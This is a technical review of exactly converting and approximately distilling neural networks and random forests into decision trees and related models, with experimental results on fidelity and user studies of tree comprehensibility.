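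Shi and colleagues used the diagrams to establish facts about all 2²⁵⁶ images. For one image of a 0, the shortest sufficient reason is three white pixels. They kept those three and filled in the others to draw something that looks like a 1, and the network still classified it as a 0. They also found a block of pixels near the middle of the image that never affects the output.

They also computed robustness, the smallest number of pixels that must change to flip the output. Their algorithm starts with a diagram of all images that get a certain output, removes those that a one-pixel change would take out of the set, and repeats this until no images remain. Counting the images at each stage gives the exact average. The two networks for 1 and 2 differ in accuracy by little more than one percentage point, but their average robustness is 11.77 and 3.62 pixels. On test images the averages are closer,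 at 4.47 and 2.61.

### A small diagram can hide a large tree

The robustness figures also give a lower bound on the size of an equivalent decision tree. For one image, the first network for 1 and 2 changes its output only if at least 27 pixels change. Changing that image to match every test on the path to a leaf with the opposite output would flip its output, so every such path must have at least 27 tests. Each of these leaves therefore receives at most one in 2²⁷ (about 134 million) of all possible images.

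If a tenth of all possible images get the opposite output, the tree needs at least 13 million leaves, even though the SDD has only 1,298 nodes. For the second network, the largest robustness is 13 pixels, and the same assumption gives a minimum of only 820 leaves. The actual shares could be smaller than a tenth, which would weaken both bounds. But the first network's bound suggests that the large gap between diagrams and trees seen in functions like majority and parity can also appear in a very small network trained on real images.

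### Converting random forests

The size of a converted forest, like that of a converted network, depends on how much the target representation must make easy to compute. In *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, Ji and Darwiche (2026) start with a circuit of AND and OR gates, which guarantees very little in this respect. They write each tree's vote for a class as a small formula and feed the formulas into a sorting network, which orders its inputs from largest to smallest by comparing pairs. For values of 0 and 1, the larger of a and b is "a OR b" and the smaller is "a AND b", so each comparison takes two gates.

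With four trees and votes a, b, c and d, the second output of the sorting network is

((a OR b) AND (c OR d)) OR (a AND b) OR (c AND d).

This is 1 exactly when at least two trees vote for the class. With more than two classes, the method compares the votes for each pair of classes. For n trees and k classes, the circuit adds on the order of n·k·log² n gates to the formulas for the trees.

Ji and Darwiche tested the method on 19 datasets, with forests of 15 to 100 trees and at most four tests on any path. The circuits had between 504 and 83,106 nodes, and none took longer than 7.11 seconds to build. With 1,000 trees, the largest circuit had 3.8 million nodes and took 324 seconds to build. This agrees with the theoretical guarantee that circuits can reproduce forests at polynomial size.

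These circuits don't make explanation queries easy, so Ji and Darwiche convert them into decision graphs in which each branch of a test is consistent with the earlier answers on the path. An algorithm can then summarize all the reasons for a decision in time proportional to the size of the graphs. The table gives average sizes and times per class for some of the forests.

| Dataset | Features | Trees | Nodes in the forest | Nodes in the circuit | Nodes in the decision graphs | Time for the graphs |
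|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xd6 | 9 | 100 | 2,858 | 2,318 | 43 | 1.7 s |
| iris | 4 | 100 | 1,084 | 8,851 | 119 | 3.9 s |
| phoneme | 5 | 64 | 1,816 | 1,849 | 46,577 | 288 s |
| waveform-21 | 21 | 9 | 279 | 551 | 341,053 | 156 s |
| ionosphere | 34 | 16 | 270 | 288 | 581,795 | 455 s |
| wine-recog | 13 | 25 | 403 | 1,576 | 2,560,011 | 3,155 s |

The number of trees in a forest is a poor predictor of its size after conversion. The 100 trees for xd6 shrink to a graph of 43 nodes, so most of the forest must be redundant, whereas the nine trees for waveform-21 grow by a factor of more than 1,000. Having few features limits the growth in some cases, but the forest for phoneme, which has only five features, still grows about 26-fold, perhaps because its trees test the same numeric features against many different cutoffs.

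An older method by Gossen and Steffen compiles forests into decision diagrams whose leaves carry the class. Ji and Darwiche cite published results for forests with the same numbers of trees and the same depth as their own. The diagrams range from 3 nodes to 33.9 million, and the slowest took 55 minutes to compile. The largest came from a 15-tree forest for the waveform-21 dataset. Ji and Darwiche's version of that forest has 465 nodes, and their circuit for it has 2,202.

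Even 33.9 million is far below the worst-case bound of about 10¹⁸ tests for merging 15 trees of 15 tests each into a single tree. The diagram has an advantage in this comparison because its branches can rejoin, unlike a tree's, but the trained forests clearly don't produce every combination of leaves that the bound allows.

Once the graphs exist, most queries take a fraction of a second. On every dataset, changing fewer than two features on average is enough to alter a decision. The answers can still be long. A decision of the ionosphere forest has 761 sufficient reasons on average, and listing them takes 77 seconds, whereas a decision of the iris forest has one.

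### Where exact conversion stops

Exact conversion runs out of memory and time well before the models reach ordinary sizes. Ji and Darwiche obtained their decision graphs for forests of at least 50 trees on 12 of the 19 datasets, and used between 9 and 32 trees on the other seven. All these forests are also shallow, while common software lets random forest trees grow much deeper by default.

The converted networks are smaller still. The digit networks have about 25 different weights and constants, and the iris network in Monke and colleagues' experiments has 91. Image classifiers in everyday use have millions, and large language models have billions. Transformer language models also multiply activations together, so fixing the on/off states of their neurons would not turn them into a set of linear rules.

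The measurements also don't establish how tree size would grow as networks approach the size of such models. When Monke and colleagues went from 12 hidden neurons to 96, the number of nodes rose from a few hundred to 7.6 million, but the dataset also grew. Separating the two effects would take a series of networks of increasing size, trained on the same large dataset and converted for all possible inputs.

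## Experiments that distil networks into approximate trees

Converting a trained network exactly tends to produce a tree too large for people to read or a diagram that only software can use. Most researchers who distil networks into trees therefore limit the tree's size and accept some disagreement with the network. Their experiments measure how much disagreement remains for trained networks, which cannot be predicted from the proofs about majority and parity.

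### The usual procedure

The procedure uses only the teacher's outputs, unlike Boix-Adserà's method, which also reads its activations.

1. Collect inputs from the training data, from random sampling or, if the teacher is a controller, from recordings of it at work.
2. Run the teacher on each input and use its output as the label, whether or not that output is correct.
3. Grow a tree from the root down, choosing at each node the test that best separates the labels.
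4. Limit the tree's depth or number of leaves, either while it grows or by pruning it afterwards.
5. Measure the fidelity by running the tree and the teacher on new inputs.

A tree with enough leaves can copy every label in step 3, so only the agreement in step 5 is evidence of a good match.

The choice of inputs in step 1 affects what the tree describes. Lu and Lee (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, draw each feature uniformly at random from its range in the data, which they consider workable for fewer than about 20 numeric features. These samples include combinations of features that never occur. When they distilled a model of Boston house prices this way, two branches of the tree contained none of the observed data, so those branches describe the teacher's predictions for houses that may not exist.

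A different random sample can also change the test at the root, and with it everything below. People who read the tree as an explanation may then get different reasons from two equally faithful trees. Lu and Lee therefore draw about 100 samples at each node and keep the most common test. In a simulated example with nine tests, eight used the same variable in every repetition, and the ninth used the same variable in 97% of repetitions. The method is too slow for large trees, so they apply it only to the tests they expect people to read.

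### Fidelity and accuracy

Fidelity compares the student's answers with the teacher's, while accuracy compares them with the correct answers. Suppose a teacher gets 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions right, and two students imitate it.

| | Disagreements where the teacher is wrong | Disagreements where the teacher is right | Fidelity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | 80 | 20 | 90% | 96% |
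| Student B | 5 | 45 | 95% | 86% |

When there are only two possible answers, a student is right whenever it disagrees with a wrong teacher. Student A is therefore the more accurate classifier, even though student B imitates the teacher more closely.

In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, a 199-node tree controls a simulated power grid better than the network it was distilled from, even though its fidelity to the network is only 78.3%. In 100 simulated episodes of up to three weeks, the tree kept the grid running to the end in 59 and the network in 37. The random forest, which agrees with the network even less often than the tree does, also completed 59 episodes.

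The paper's explanations for the tree's gain over the network include that the network had not finished training and that it chose its actions partly at random, whereas the tree always takes the same action in the same state. Some of the gain may therefore come from removing the randomness. A network that always took its most probable action would make a fairer comparison.

The tree also relies on different inputs from the network. The researchers shuffled the values of one input at a time to measure how much each model depended on it. The load on one power line mattered most to the network, while the switch position of one grid element mattered most to both students. The paper notes that this test can mislead when inputs are correlated. But if the result is right, the tree is a poor explanation of how the network decides, even though it is a good controller.

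### TREPAN, soft trees and VIPER

Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published TREPAN, an early method of this kind, in 1996. When few data points reach a node, TREPAN uses the network to label extra inputs, so the lower tests don't depend on a handful of examples. Its trees gave the same output as their networks on about 86% to 96% of test inputs across four datasets. The user could limit the number of tests, so the trees were small enough to print on a page. However, a single TREPAN test can check whether at least m of n conditions hold, which is a threshold gate with equal weights. One such test can compute majority, so the exponential bounds for ordinary trees do not apply to TREPAN's trees.

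In 2017, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton distilled a neural network into a soft decision tree. Each node computes a weighted sum of all the inputs and converts it into a probability of going right. The most probable path determines the output. On images of handwritten digits, the network reached an accuracy of 99.2%. A soft tree of depth eight reached 94.5% when it learned from the true labels and 96.8% when it learned from the network.

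Few people could follow such a tree. In *EDIT*, Yoo and Sael calculate that explaining one decision takes d(p + 1) + c numbers, where d is the depth, p the number of features and c the number of classes. A tree of depth eight that classifies 784-pixel images of digits would need 6,290 numbers. They distil random forests into soft trees and remove half the weights and the rarely used branches. Their trees have up to 498 times fewer parameters than the forests. But with 166 features, as in one of their datasets, a path of eight tests would still involve about 660 weights.

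Controllers pose an additional problem, because a tree's small mistakes can soon lead it to states that are missing from the teacher's recordings. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the standard remedy, an algorithm called DAgger. It runs the tree, records the action the teacher would take in each state the tree reached, adds these examples to the data, and refits the tree.

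VIPER, which Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama introduced in 2018, concentrates training on the states where the choice of action matters most. *SPOT* (2025) explains that it identifies these states from the teacher's estimates of future reward, and so obtains smaller and more accurate trees than plain imitation. A VIPER tree with 769 nodes achieved a perfect score in the video game Pong, using measurements such as the ball's position instead of raw pixels. That tree would be tedious to read in full, but software could prove facts about it. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists stability, robustness and correctness among the properties that VIPER's trees let researchers verify. It also reports that a later method, MoËT, achieves higher fidelity and reward than VIPER.

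### Fidelity as the tree grows

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* gives the clearest recent measurements of how fidelity changes with tree size. It distils networks that steer simulated drones, which exchange messages while searching a grid for targets. Fidelity was 91.2% at depth 10, 95.4% at depth 12, 97.9% at depth 15 and 98.3% at depth 20. Increasing the depth from 15 to 20 more than doubled the number of tests but removed only about a fifth of the remaining disagreements between tree and network.

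The variables available to the tree had a larger effect than its depth. With the 14 numbers that a drone observes directly, a tree of depth 15 reached only 78.2%. Adding features such as the distance to the nearest target raised this to 89.4%, adding message features raised it to 94.7%, and adding task features, such as the time remaining, raised it to 97.9%. The distance feature probably helps because a tree that tests one coordinate at a time needs many tests to approximate a distance.

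Such features move part of the complexity out of the tree. "Distance to the nearest target" is easy to understand, but another feature summarizes the network's attention to a neighbor using a table with 2,560 entries. Fewer than 3% of the tests use features of this kind, so the effect on these trees is small. In general, though, counting nodes can make a tree look simpler than it is.

Fidelity also depends on the teacher's design. The drones that gave 97.9% fidelity choose their messages from a list of 128 codes. Trees reached only 84.7% and 86.3% for two kinds of network that send lists of continuous numbers. All three kinds succeed at the task about equally often, in 70% to 74% of episodes, so it may be possible to train a network that is easier to distil without making it worse at the task.

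*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* measures reward instead of fidelity. The trees in this table have at most 1,024 leaves.

| Task | Network's average reward | Tree's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 500 | 488 |
| Swimmer (a swimming robot) | 355 | 355 |
| LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) | 149 | 233 |
| HalfCheetah (a running robot) | 8,898 | 5,023 |
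| Walker2d (a walking robot) | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The paper suggests that the limit on leaves caused the poor results with the running and walking robots. This is plausible because each leaf holds a single action, so a tree with 1,024 leaves can use at most 1,024 different combinations of joint forces. Testing this explanation would require larger trees.

The trees for easy tasks were much larger than necessary. The CartPole tree grew far beyond the size it needed when the limit allowed it, but pruning could reduce it from eight leaves to six without losing performance. The size of a distilled tree is therefore a poor guide to the size of the smallest tree that would work. On a version of the landing task with continuous controls, the pruned trees earned 90% of the network's reward with 1,024 leaves, 52% with 116 leaves and 78% with 32. Rewards varied so much between episodes that the 32-leaf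 tree may have beaten the 116-leaf tree partly by chance.

The shape of the tree can also matter. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) compares trees with 3, 7, 15 and 31 tests. With enough tests, trees that grew deeper on some branches than on others came closer to the teacher's reward than full trees with the same number of tests.

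### A readable top on a large tree

Using the Boston house prices, a tabular dataset, Lu and Lee distilled a random forest into a decision tree. The procedure is the same for a neural network. On test data, the mean squared error was 10.9 for the forest, 14.9 for the distilled tree, and 24.9 for an ordinary tree trained directly on the data. Distillation therefore closed about 70% of the gap between the ordinary tree and the forest.

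However, only the top of the distilled tree is meant to be read. It consists of a few carefully chosen tests on features such as the number of rooms and the level of air pollution. Below these tests, Lu and Lee use the ordinary method to grow large subtrees that keep the predictions accurate but that they don't expect anyone to read. The error of 14.9 is for the whole tree, including these subtrees.

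They measure how much of the tree's total reduction in error comes from the readable tests. The share is 74.5% when the teacher is the forest, but only 26.3% when it is a support vector machine, another model that is hard to read. The two teachers have similar accuracy (the support vector machine has an error of 13.4). The diagram of the second tree therefore leaves out most of what determines the predictions. Other work on distillation could usefully report this share alongside the diagram.

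### Logic networks as students

If the tree shape is the main obstacle, a discrete student of another form might match the teacher more closely. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (Suh and Jha, 2026) uses students built from gates that apply a Boolean operation, such as AND or XOR, to two inputs. The first layer turns numbers into tests such as "x > 5". The last layer counts how many of each class's gates output 1, and the student predicts the class with the highest count.

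This form avoids the exponential growth that majority and parity cause in trees. The last layer can compute majority by counting, and n − 1 XOR gates compute the parity of n inputs.

Suh and Jha trained such students on 20 tabular datasets, with and without a neural network as teacher. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each class so that small classes count as much as large ones. The following figures are their results averaged over all the datasets.

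| Model | Mean balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neural network (teacher) | 85.5% |
| Logic network without a teacher | 76.9% |
| Logic network with a teacher, four variants of the method | 76.4% to 77.9% |
| Best of the four variants, chosen separately for each dataset | 79.9% |

No single variant improves the average by more than one percentage point. The three-point gain in the last row depends on choosing the best of four results on the test data, which would produce an apparent gain even if the variants differed only by chance. The largest improvement, from 59.4% to 74.9% on a liver dataset, occurs in only one variant, while the other three reach 60% to 64%.

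The students also remain far behind the teacher on some tasks, such as letter recognition, where the teacher reaches 97.0% and the best student 75.5%. Suh and Jha attribute the difficulty to training, because the signal that adjusts the gates weakens as it passes back through the layers. A language can therefore contain a small model of a function that the usual training method fails to find, much as a small tree can exist but be hard to find.

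Suh and Jha report neither fidelity nor results for distilled trees, so the experiment doesn't show whether logic networks make better students than trees. Some of their models are small enough to trace by hand. One that diagnoses hepatitis C uses four of the 12 available features. For one patient it counts eight votes for disease and seven for health, and Suh and Jha explain the diagnosis by the levels of three substances in the blood. Their explanation lists the conditions behind the eight votes but leaves out the seven for health, although changing one vote could have changed the result. Two of the listed conditions are nearly the same, since one tests whether a level is above 40.16 and the other whether that level is above 40.62.

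### Compressing forests into networks

*Minimax Rates and Spectral Distillation for Tree Ensembles* (Vu and Watson, 2026) goes in the opposite direction, distilling forests into small neural networks that fit on cheap devices. A forest predicts a weighted average of the training labels, with more weight on examples that often share a leaf with the new input. The network learns the 50 most important patterns in these weights.

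They compared the method with others that prune forests or extract rules from them, on 18 datasets with a fixed memory budget. At 10 kilobytes, about a thousandth the size of the original forests, the small networks had the best average rank. On a concrete-strength dataset, the forest explained 91% of the variance, the small network 80%, the two pruning methods 50% and 74%, and a set of extracted rules 73%.

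These results fit the theoretical ranking, in which networks are the most succinct language, but they are weak evidence for it. The ranking concerns how the size of exactly equivalent models grows, whereas these experiments compare particular algorithms at a fixed memory budget. The small network's advantage shrank when the teacher was a boosted forest, and on the concrete dataset both rule-extraction methods beat it at 10 kilobytes. Vu and Watson acknowledge that their student models give up the interpretability of trees, but a tree may be the wrong target for someone who only wants a small model.

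### Outside the training distribution

A simplified model can match the original on familiar data but not on new data. Suppose that a network approves a loan when the applicant's income is more than twice their debt, and that everyone in the data has a debt of about 20,000. A tree that checks only whether income is above 40,000 has a fidelity close to 100% on this data. If someone with an income of 60,000 and a debt of 100,000 applies, the tree approves the loan and the network refuses it.

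In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this effect in trained transformers. Their students are simplified versions of the same network, not trees. The first task is to close brackets in the right order, with 20 bracket types nested up to ten deep. They compressed the vectors that determine which earlier brackets the network attends to, keeping as few as four dimensions.

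On familiar arrangements of brackets, the compressed model almost always made the same predictions as the original. On new arrangements, the original was still nearly perfect, but the compressed model often differed from it. Anyone who relied on the compressed model would have underestimated how well the original generalizes.

Another simplification overestimated the original network's accuracy. Friedman and colleagues forced the network to attend to only one earlier bracket at a time. The simplified model matched the original well at the nesting depths used in training. On more deeply nested brackets, it did slightly better than the original, which was about 75% accurate. A user therefore can't assume that a simplified model's accuracy is a cautious estimate of the original's.

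The effect also appeared in larger models that complete computer code. Models trained on Java agreed with their simplified versions less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. Simplifying a component that copies words from earlier in the program had the largest effect, reducing agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. However, more deeply nested Java code caused no clear drop, so unfamiliar data do not always expose a difference.

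Friedman and colleagues suggest that a simplification keeps the features that vary most in the sample and loses weaker ones that matter only outside it. A distilled tree carries the same risk, because its training data give no reason to test a variable that never affects the labels in them. The drone study warns that its results assume random starting positions and may not hold if the drones start close together or near the boundary. The power grid study warns that rules based on switch positions may fail when the same positions occur under different electrical conditions. Both studies evaluate their trees on the kinds of situation that produced the training data, so it is unknown how much this problem affects these trees.

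### Rare inputs

Even on familiar data, fidelity is an average, so a tree with 97.9% fidelity could mispredict the network's output on every input of a particular kind if that kind makes up at most 2.1% of the data.

In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, 7% of the disagreements between the tree and the network occur when another drone is close enough to risk a collision. How often the tree disagrees with the network in these states depends on how common they are. The rate is about 1.5% if they make up 10% of all states, but about 15% if they make up 1%.

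Small errors also add up over time. An episode lasts up to 200 steps, so a tree with 97.9% fidelity disagrees with its network about four times per drone in a full-length episode. The paper derives a worst-case upper bound on the network's collision probability, which is the tree's collision probability plus 200 × 2.1%. The added term alone is 4.2, and no probability exceeds 1, so the paper calls the bound vacuous.

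The researchers therefore simulated the original networks for 10,000 episodes. The networks collided in 0.2% of episodes and captured all the targets in 48.2%, compared with 0.3% and 43.8% in the model built from the trees. The trees thus predicted the average collision rate well, but task success less well.

Sampling can also miss rare situations. If a dangerous situation occurs once in 100,000 inputs, a test set of 20,000 has an 82% chance of containing no example of it, but it will occur about ten times in a million decisions. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* reports that some of the least-visited nodes in a tree are essential for a high reward, so its best pruning method runs the tree again before accepting each cut.

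To guarantee that a tree agrees with the network, one must search all inputs for disagreements rather than test a sample. For each leaf, a solver can check whether any input that reaches it gets a different output from the network than from the leaf. This is NP-hard in general, like the explanation queries for networks, but it may be feasible for small networks. If the solver finds a disagreement, it also returns an input that shows it.

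### Rudin's argument and the replies

In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin turned the problem of disagreement into a general objection to surrogates, which are readable models used to explain another model that remains in use. A surrogate that matched the original everywhere would make the original unnecessary. Any other surrogate misdescribes the original somewhere, and the person who receives an explanation can't tell whether their own case is affected. With a fidelity of 90%, the explanation is wrong for one decision in ten.

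Agreement on the output isn't enough either, because the surrogate may use different features to reach the same answer, as the power grid tree apparently does. Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions should use models that are interpretable from the start, such as sparse decision trees and simple scoring systems, and argues that such models often lose little or no accuracy on data with meaningful features.

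The claim that an imperfect surrogate must be wrong somewhere is true by definition. The replies instead concern what the tree is for.

One reply is to discard the teacher network and keep only the tree. Suh and Jha do this, and the power grid study proposes its tree as a candidate controller. The network is then only a training aid, so the tree has no other model to misdescribe. This is compatible with Rudin's position, and its value depends on whether distillation produces a readable model that is better than one trained directly. Distillation clearly did so for the Boston house prices, if one counts the unread subtrees, but it made little difference on average for the logic networks.

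The drone study keeps its networks and checks in simulation whether they share each important property of the trees. This is a reasonable safeguard, but most of the evidence about the networks then comes from the simulation, which doesn't require a tree. The tree is still useful for diagnosis. The study suggests extracting the parts that lead to likely collisions and having engineers inspect them. These parts have only 8 to 15 nodes.

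Lu and Lee use their trees partly to learn about the data. The tree from the forest emphasizes air pollution, while the one from the support vector machine emphasizes crime. They consider both valid and suggest choosing the one that suits the client's interests. That may be fine for exploring a housing market, but an applicant who wants to know why a particular model refused a loan needs to know which factors that model used.

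The evidence on Rudin's claim about accuracy is mixed. On Suh and Jha's datasets, the neural networks are on average 8.6 percentage points more accurate than the logic networks trained without them, which suggests that choosing a readable model can reduce accuracy. But the comparison doesn't include the sparse trees and scoring systems that Rudin recommends, which could lose less accuracy.

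## Studies of how large a tree people can follow

Rudin's advice and the practice of distilling networks into small trees both assume that people understand small trees better than large ones. If size did not affect understanding, the exponential lower bounds would matter for storage and computing time but not for interpretability. Researchers have tested this assumption on people, mostly with very small trees.

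"Following a tree" can mean tracing one prediction or knowing the whole model. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls a model simulatable if a person can work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. He adds that for trees the term could refer to the total number of nodes or to the length of the path from root to leaf, since the first may grow much faster than the second. The longest path sets the maximum work for one prediction. A tree has one if-then rule per leaf, as *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) notes, so the number of leaves measures how much a person must read to know the whole model.

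Designers of trees differ on which quantity to limit. *Beyond Sparsity* (2017) uses the average path length, because counting nodes might penalize an accurate tree that handles most inputs with short paths and needs long ones only for a few outliers. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) caps the depth at six, which still allows 64 leaves. *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (2023) prefers a depth limit of four over 20, partly because the deeper trees' explanations exceed a cited limit on human understanding of five to nine items. That limit probably applies more to remembering a rule than to tracing it, since a reader with the tree on paper can check one test at a time.

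### Trees with 3 to 11 leaves

Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) ran the most detailed of these experiments on tree size, reported in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* They recruited 69 people (students, data-mining researchers and other IT specialists), 52 of whom answered all 98 questions. The trees had 3 to 11 leaves and a depth of 2 to 7, and sorted animals into classes such as mammals and reptiles using familiar features such as feathers and fins.

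| Task | Correct answers | Mean time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 97.6% | 17.8 s |
| Say which features would have to change to put it in another class | 87.7% | 27.3 s |
| Check a statement against the tree | 96.0% | 15.9 s |
| Find an unusual property within a class, such as a bird that can't fly | 72.8% | 25.9 s |

People can classify an animal by following a single path, but they have to search the tree to find an unusual property. More than a quarter of their answers to questions about unusual properties were wrong, even though no tree had more than 11 leaves. Data-mining experts answered 89% of these questions correctly, and students answered 64% correctly.

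Piltaver and colleagues varied one property of the trees at a time. When the answer to a classification question lay deeper in the tree, people took significantly longer in 13 of 18 comparisons but did not make more mistakes. The depth of the answer had a stronger effect than the number of leaves. However, when people rated how comprehensible 11 whole trees were, the average rating had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves and only 0.57 with the depth. People's behaviour therefore reflects the mathematical distinction between one path and the whole model.

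On average, participants rated even the hardest of these trees as easier than "difficult to comprehend". Piltaver and colleagues warn against generalizing to large trees, but they consider the small sizes acceptable because people rarely use large trees in practice.

Knowing a whole model also means being able to use it from memory. In *Interactive Summarization and Exploration of Top Aggregate Query Answers* (2018), people sorted database records using patterns taken from a decision tree, sometimes with the patterns in view and sometimes from memory. In one setting, the tree had a depth of seven and ten leaves for the records of interest. People identified the top records well with the patterns in view, but significantly less accurately from memory.

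Some people don't want to see the whole model. *EUCA* (2021) asked lay users about different forms of explanation, and several found even a tree with two features and two layers more than they needed. One wanted to see only the branch that applied to their own house.

### Tables, rules and new concepts

The same content can be easier to use in a different format. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared three formats on a credit-scoring task. According to Piltaver and colleagues, the participants were business students with no experience of any of the formats. They classified cases, checked statements and judged whether two models were equivalent. The results favored decision tables in which each case matches exactly one row.

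The lower bound for majority also applies to tables, though. Each row has to determine the output by itself, so the argument about shared leaves holds for rows too. A table of this kind for the majority of 101 variables needs at least 4 × 10²⁹ rows.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested people on sets of if-then rules with 2, 5 or 10 lines to measure the effect of length. The rules recommended food or medicine for imaginary aliens, so that outside knowledge would not help. They recruited 900 people for six experiments and kept the 367 who passed the practice questions and didn't appear distracted.

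In the two experiments on length, each extra line added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, although the effect was statistically significant in only one. Each new concept, such as a named combination of conditions, added about six seconds. Neither extra lines nor new concepts had a clear effect on accuracy, possibly because the instructions put accuracy ahead of speed. Across all six experiments, questions about what would happen if one observation changed took about 9 to 21 seconds longer than plain predictions and produced more errors.

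New concepts take effort to understand, which matters for distilled trees that test computed features, such as the distance to the nearest target in the drone trees. Lage and colleagues also found that people answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when a concept was written out within the rules than when it was named and defined separately. Shortening a tree by inventing features may therefore not make it quicker to read.

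In *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets* (2021), readers finished a prediction task about 19 seconds faster when the same feature was lined up across all rules. Accuracy was close to 100% with or without this layout.

### Running trees and networks by hand

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to run three models by hand. They analyzed the answers of the 930 who passed a basic addition check and said they had made a full effort. Each person received a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) and a network with three hidden neurons. The data had two, three or five inputs and were simple enough that every model classified the test data perfectly. People first worked out a model's output, using a worksheet that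 led them through the arithmetic, and then said what the output would be if one input changed slightly. Guessing would get half the answers right on either question.

| Model | Original input | Changed input | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

For the network, people's answers about changed inputs were not significantly better than guessing, and some people spent more than 30 minutes on the original calculation. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) similarly reports that people completed five prompts faster with a tree or a decision list than with a small network, and rated the tree and the list as more usable and interpretable.

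Slack and colleagues also counted the elementary operations in each prediction. Reaching a leaf five tests deep takes 17 operations, and reaching one ten tests deep takes 32. People's accuracy with trees fell as the count rose, whereas Piltaver and colleagues had found no such decline on their classification task. The results may differ because Slack and colleagues used trees that tested abstract numbers instead of familiar animal features and had some longer paths.

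The results for logistic regression are relevant to trees converted exactly from ReLU networks because each test in such a tree is also a weighted sum. Only 64% of people got a single logistic regression right, and a tree converted from a network with 12 hidden neurons can require up to 12 weighted sums on one path.

### Trees that people can edit

People do not always predict a model well from a small tree. In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) distilled networks into trees with at most four levels and 16 leaves. The networks used four or five features to predict income, house prices or heart disease, and the trees gave the same output as the networks in about 97% of cases. The 43 participants, recruited through a university mailing list, predicted the network's output for 20 cases per task. Some could only read the tree, while others could also edit its rules, by hand or with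 automatic suggestions, and the network changed to follow the edits. The table gives the share of predictions that were correct when participants could see the tree.

| Task | Read only | Edited by hand | Edited with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 77.1% | 87.5% | 91.9% |
| House prices | 61.9% | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Heart disease | 74.4% | 92.8% | 93.9% |

The read-only result for house prices is surprising because anyone who traced each case through the tree should have scored close to 97%, but people did no better with the tree than without it (61.6%). They apparently didn't trace it consistently. Some may have followed their own judgment instead, as one participant objected that having more bedrooms led to a low price in part of the tree.

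The higher scores after editing don't prove that editing helps people understand a given model, because the groups were predicting the outputs of different models. Those who edited were partly predicting the results of rules they had written themselves. Editing also made the network less accurate on data like its original training data. Its accuracy was 78.9% in the read-only group, 59.8% after manual edits and 69.9% after edits with suggestions. The suggestions cut the average editing time from 7.2 minutes to 3.4.

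Popowski and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, also find that familiarity matters. Participants predicted an algorithm's behaviour with 85% accuracy when, roughly, its underlying concept came easily to mind, formed a single idea, and worked the way they would apply it. Accuracy averaged 54% for other algorithms, and failing just one of these conditions usually brought it close to the baseline. By this standard, "more than half of the inputs are 1" may be easy to grasp even though its smallest tree is enormous. The number of nodes measures how hard a tree is to read, and the function it computes can be far easier to understand.

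Counting correct predictions may also overestimate how well people understand a model. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) tested people on a simulated time-series classifier, with explanations that highlighted part of each curve. It notes that a participant could predict well by associating a highlighted shape with a class, without understanding the rule.

### A tree with a million leaves

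A full tree of depth 20, such as the smallest tree for the parity of 20 inputs, has 1,048,576 leaves. Tracing one prediction takes 20 tests, or 62 operations if Slack and colleagues' count extends to that depth. This is tedious but feasible, though a reader who gets each test right 99% of the time would reach the correct leaf in about 82% of cases.

Checking how a prediction would change if one variable were different takes more work. If each path tests 20 different Boolean variables, changing the first one leads to 19 new tests, changing the second leads to 18, and so on, so checking all 20 single changes takes 190 further tests. Reading the whole tree at one leaf per second would take 12 days without a break, and the memory experiment suggests that a reader would remember very little of it. An applicant can therefore use the tree to check their own loan decision, but nobody could read through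 it to confirm that it never uses a protected attribute.

Lipton objects on these grounds to calling decision trees inherently interpretable. He argues that a deep tree, an unwieldy rule list or a linear model with very many inputs could be less transparent than a fairly compact network. Parity supports his argument if the aim is to understand the whole model. Its network for 20 inputs has only 21 gates, and one sentence can describe all the hidden ones.

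His objection is weaker for a single prediction. Someone who works through that network connection by connection must add up 420 products, compared with 20 tests in the tree. A reader who notices that all the hidden gates add up the same inputs needs to count only once, but a trained network may not have this pattern. The experiment by Slack and colleagues also favors trees, though only for models small enough to run by hand.

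Software can still answer questions about a large tree that are NP-hard for networks. This helps little with 20 Boolean inputs, because a computer can run the network on every combination. With 100 inputs that is impossible, but a tree with a million leaves is still easy to search. This is a good reason to want such a tree for verification, but Lipton's point about human readers still holds, because they would be relying on the software's answers instead of reading the model.

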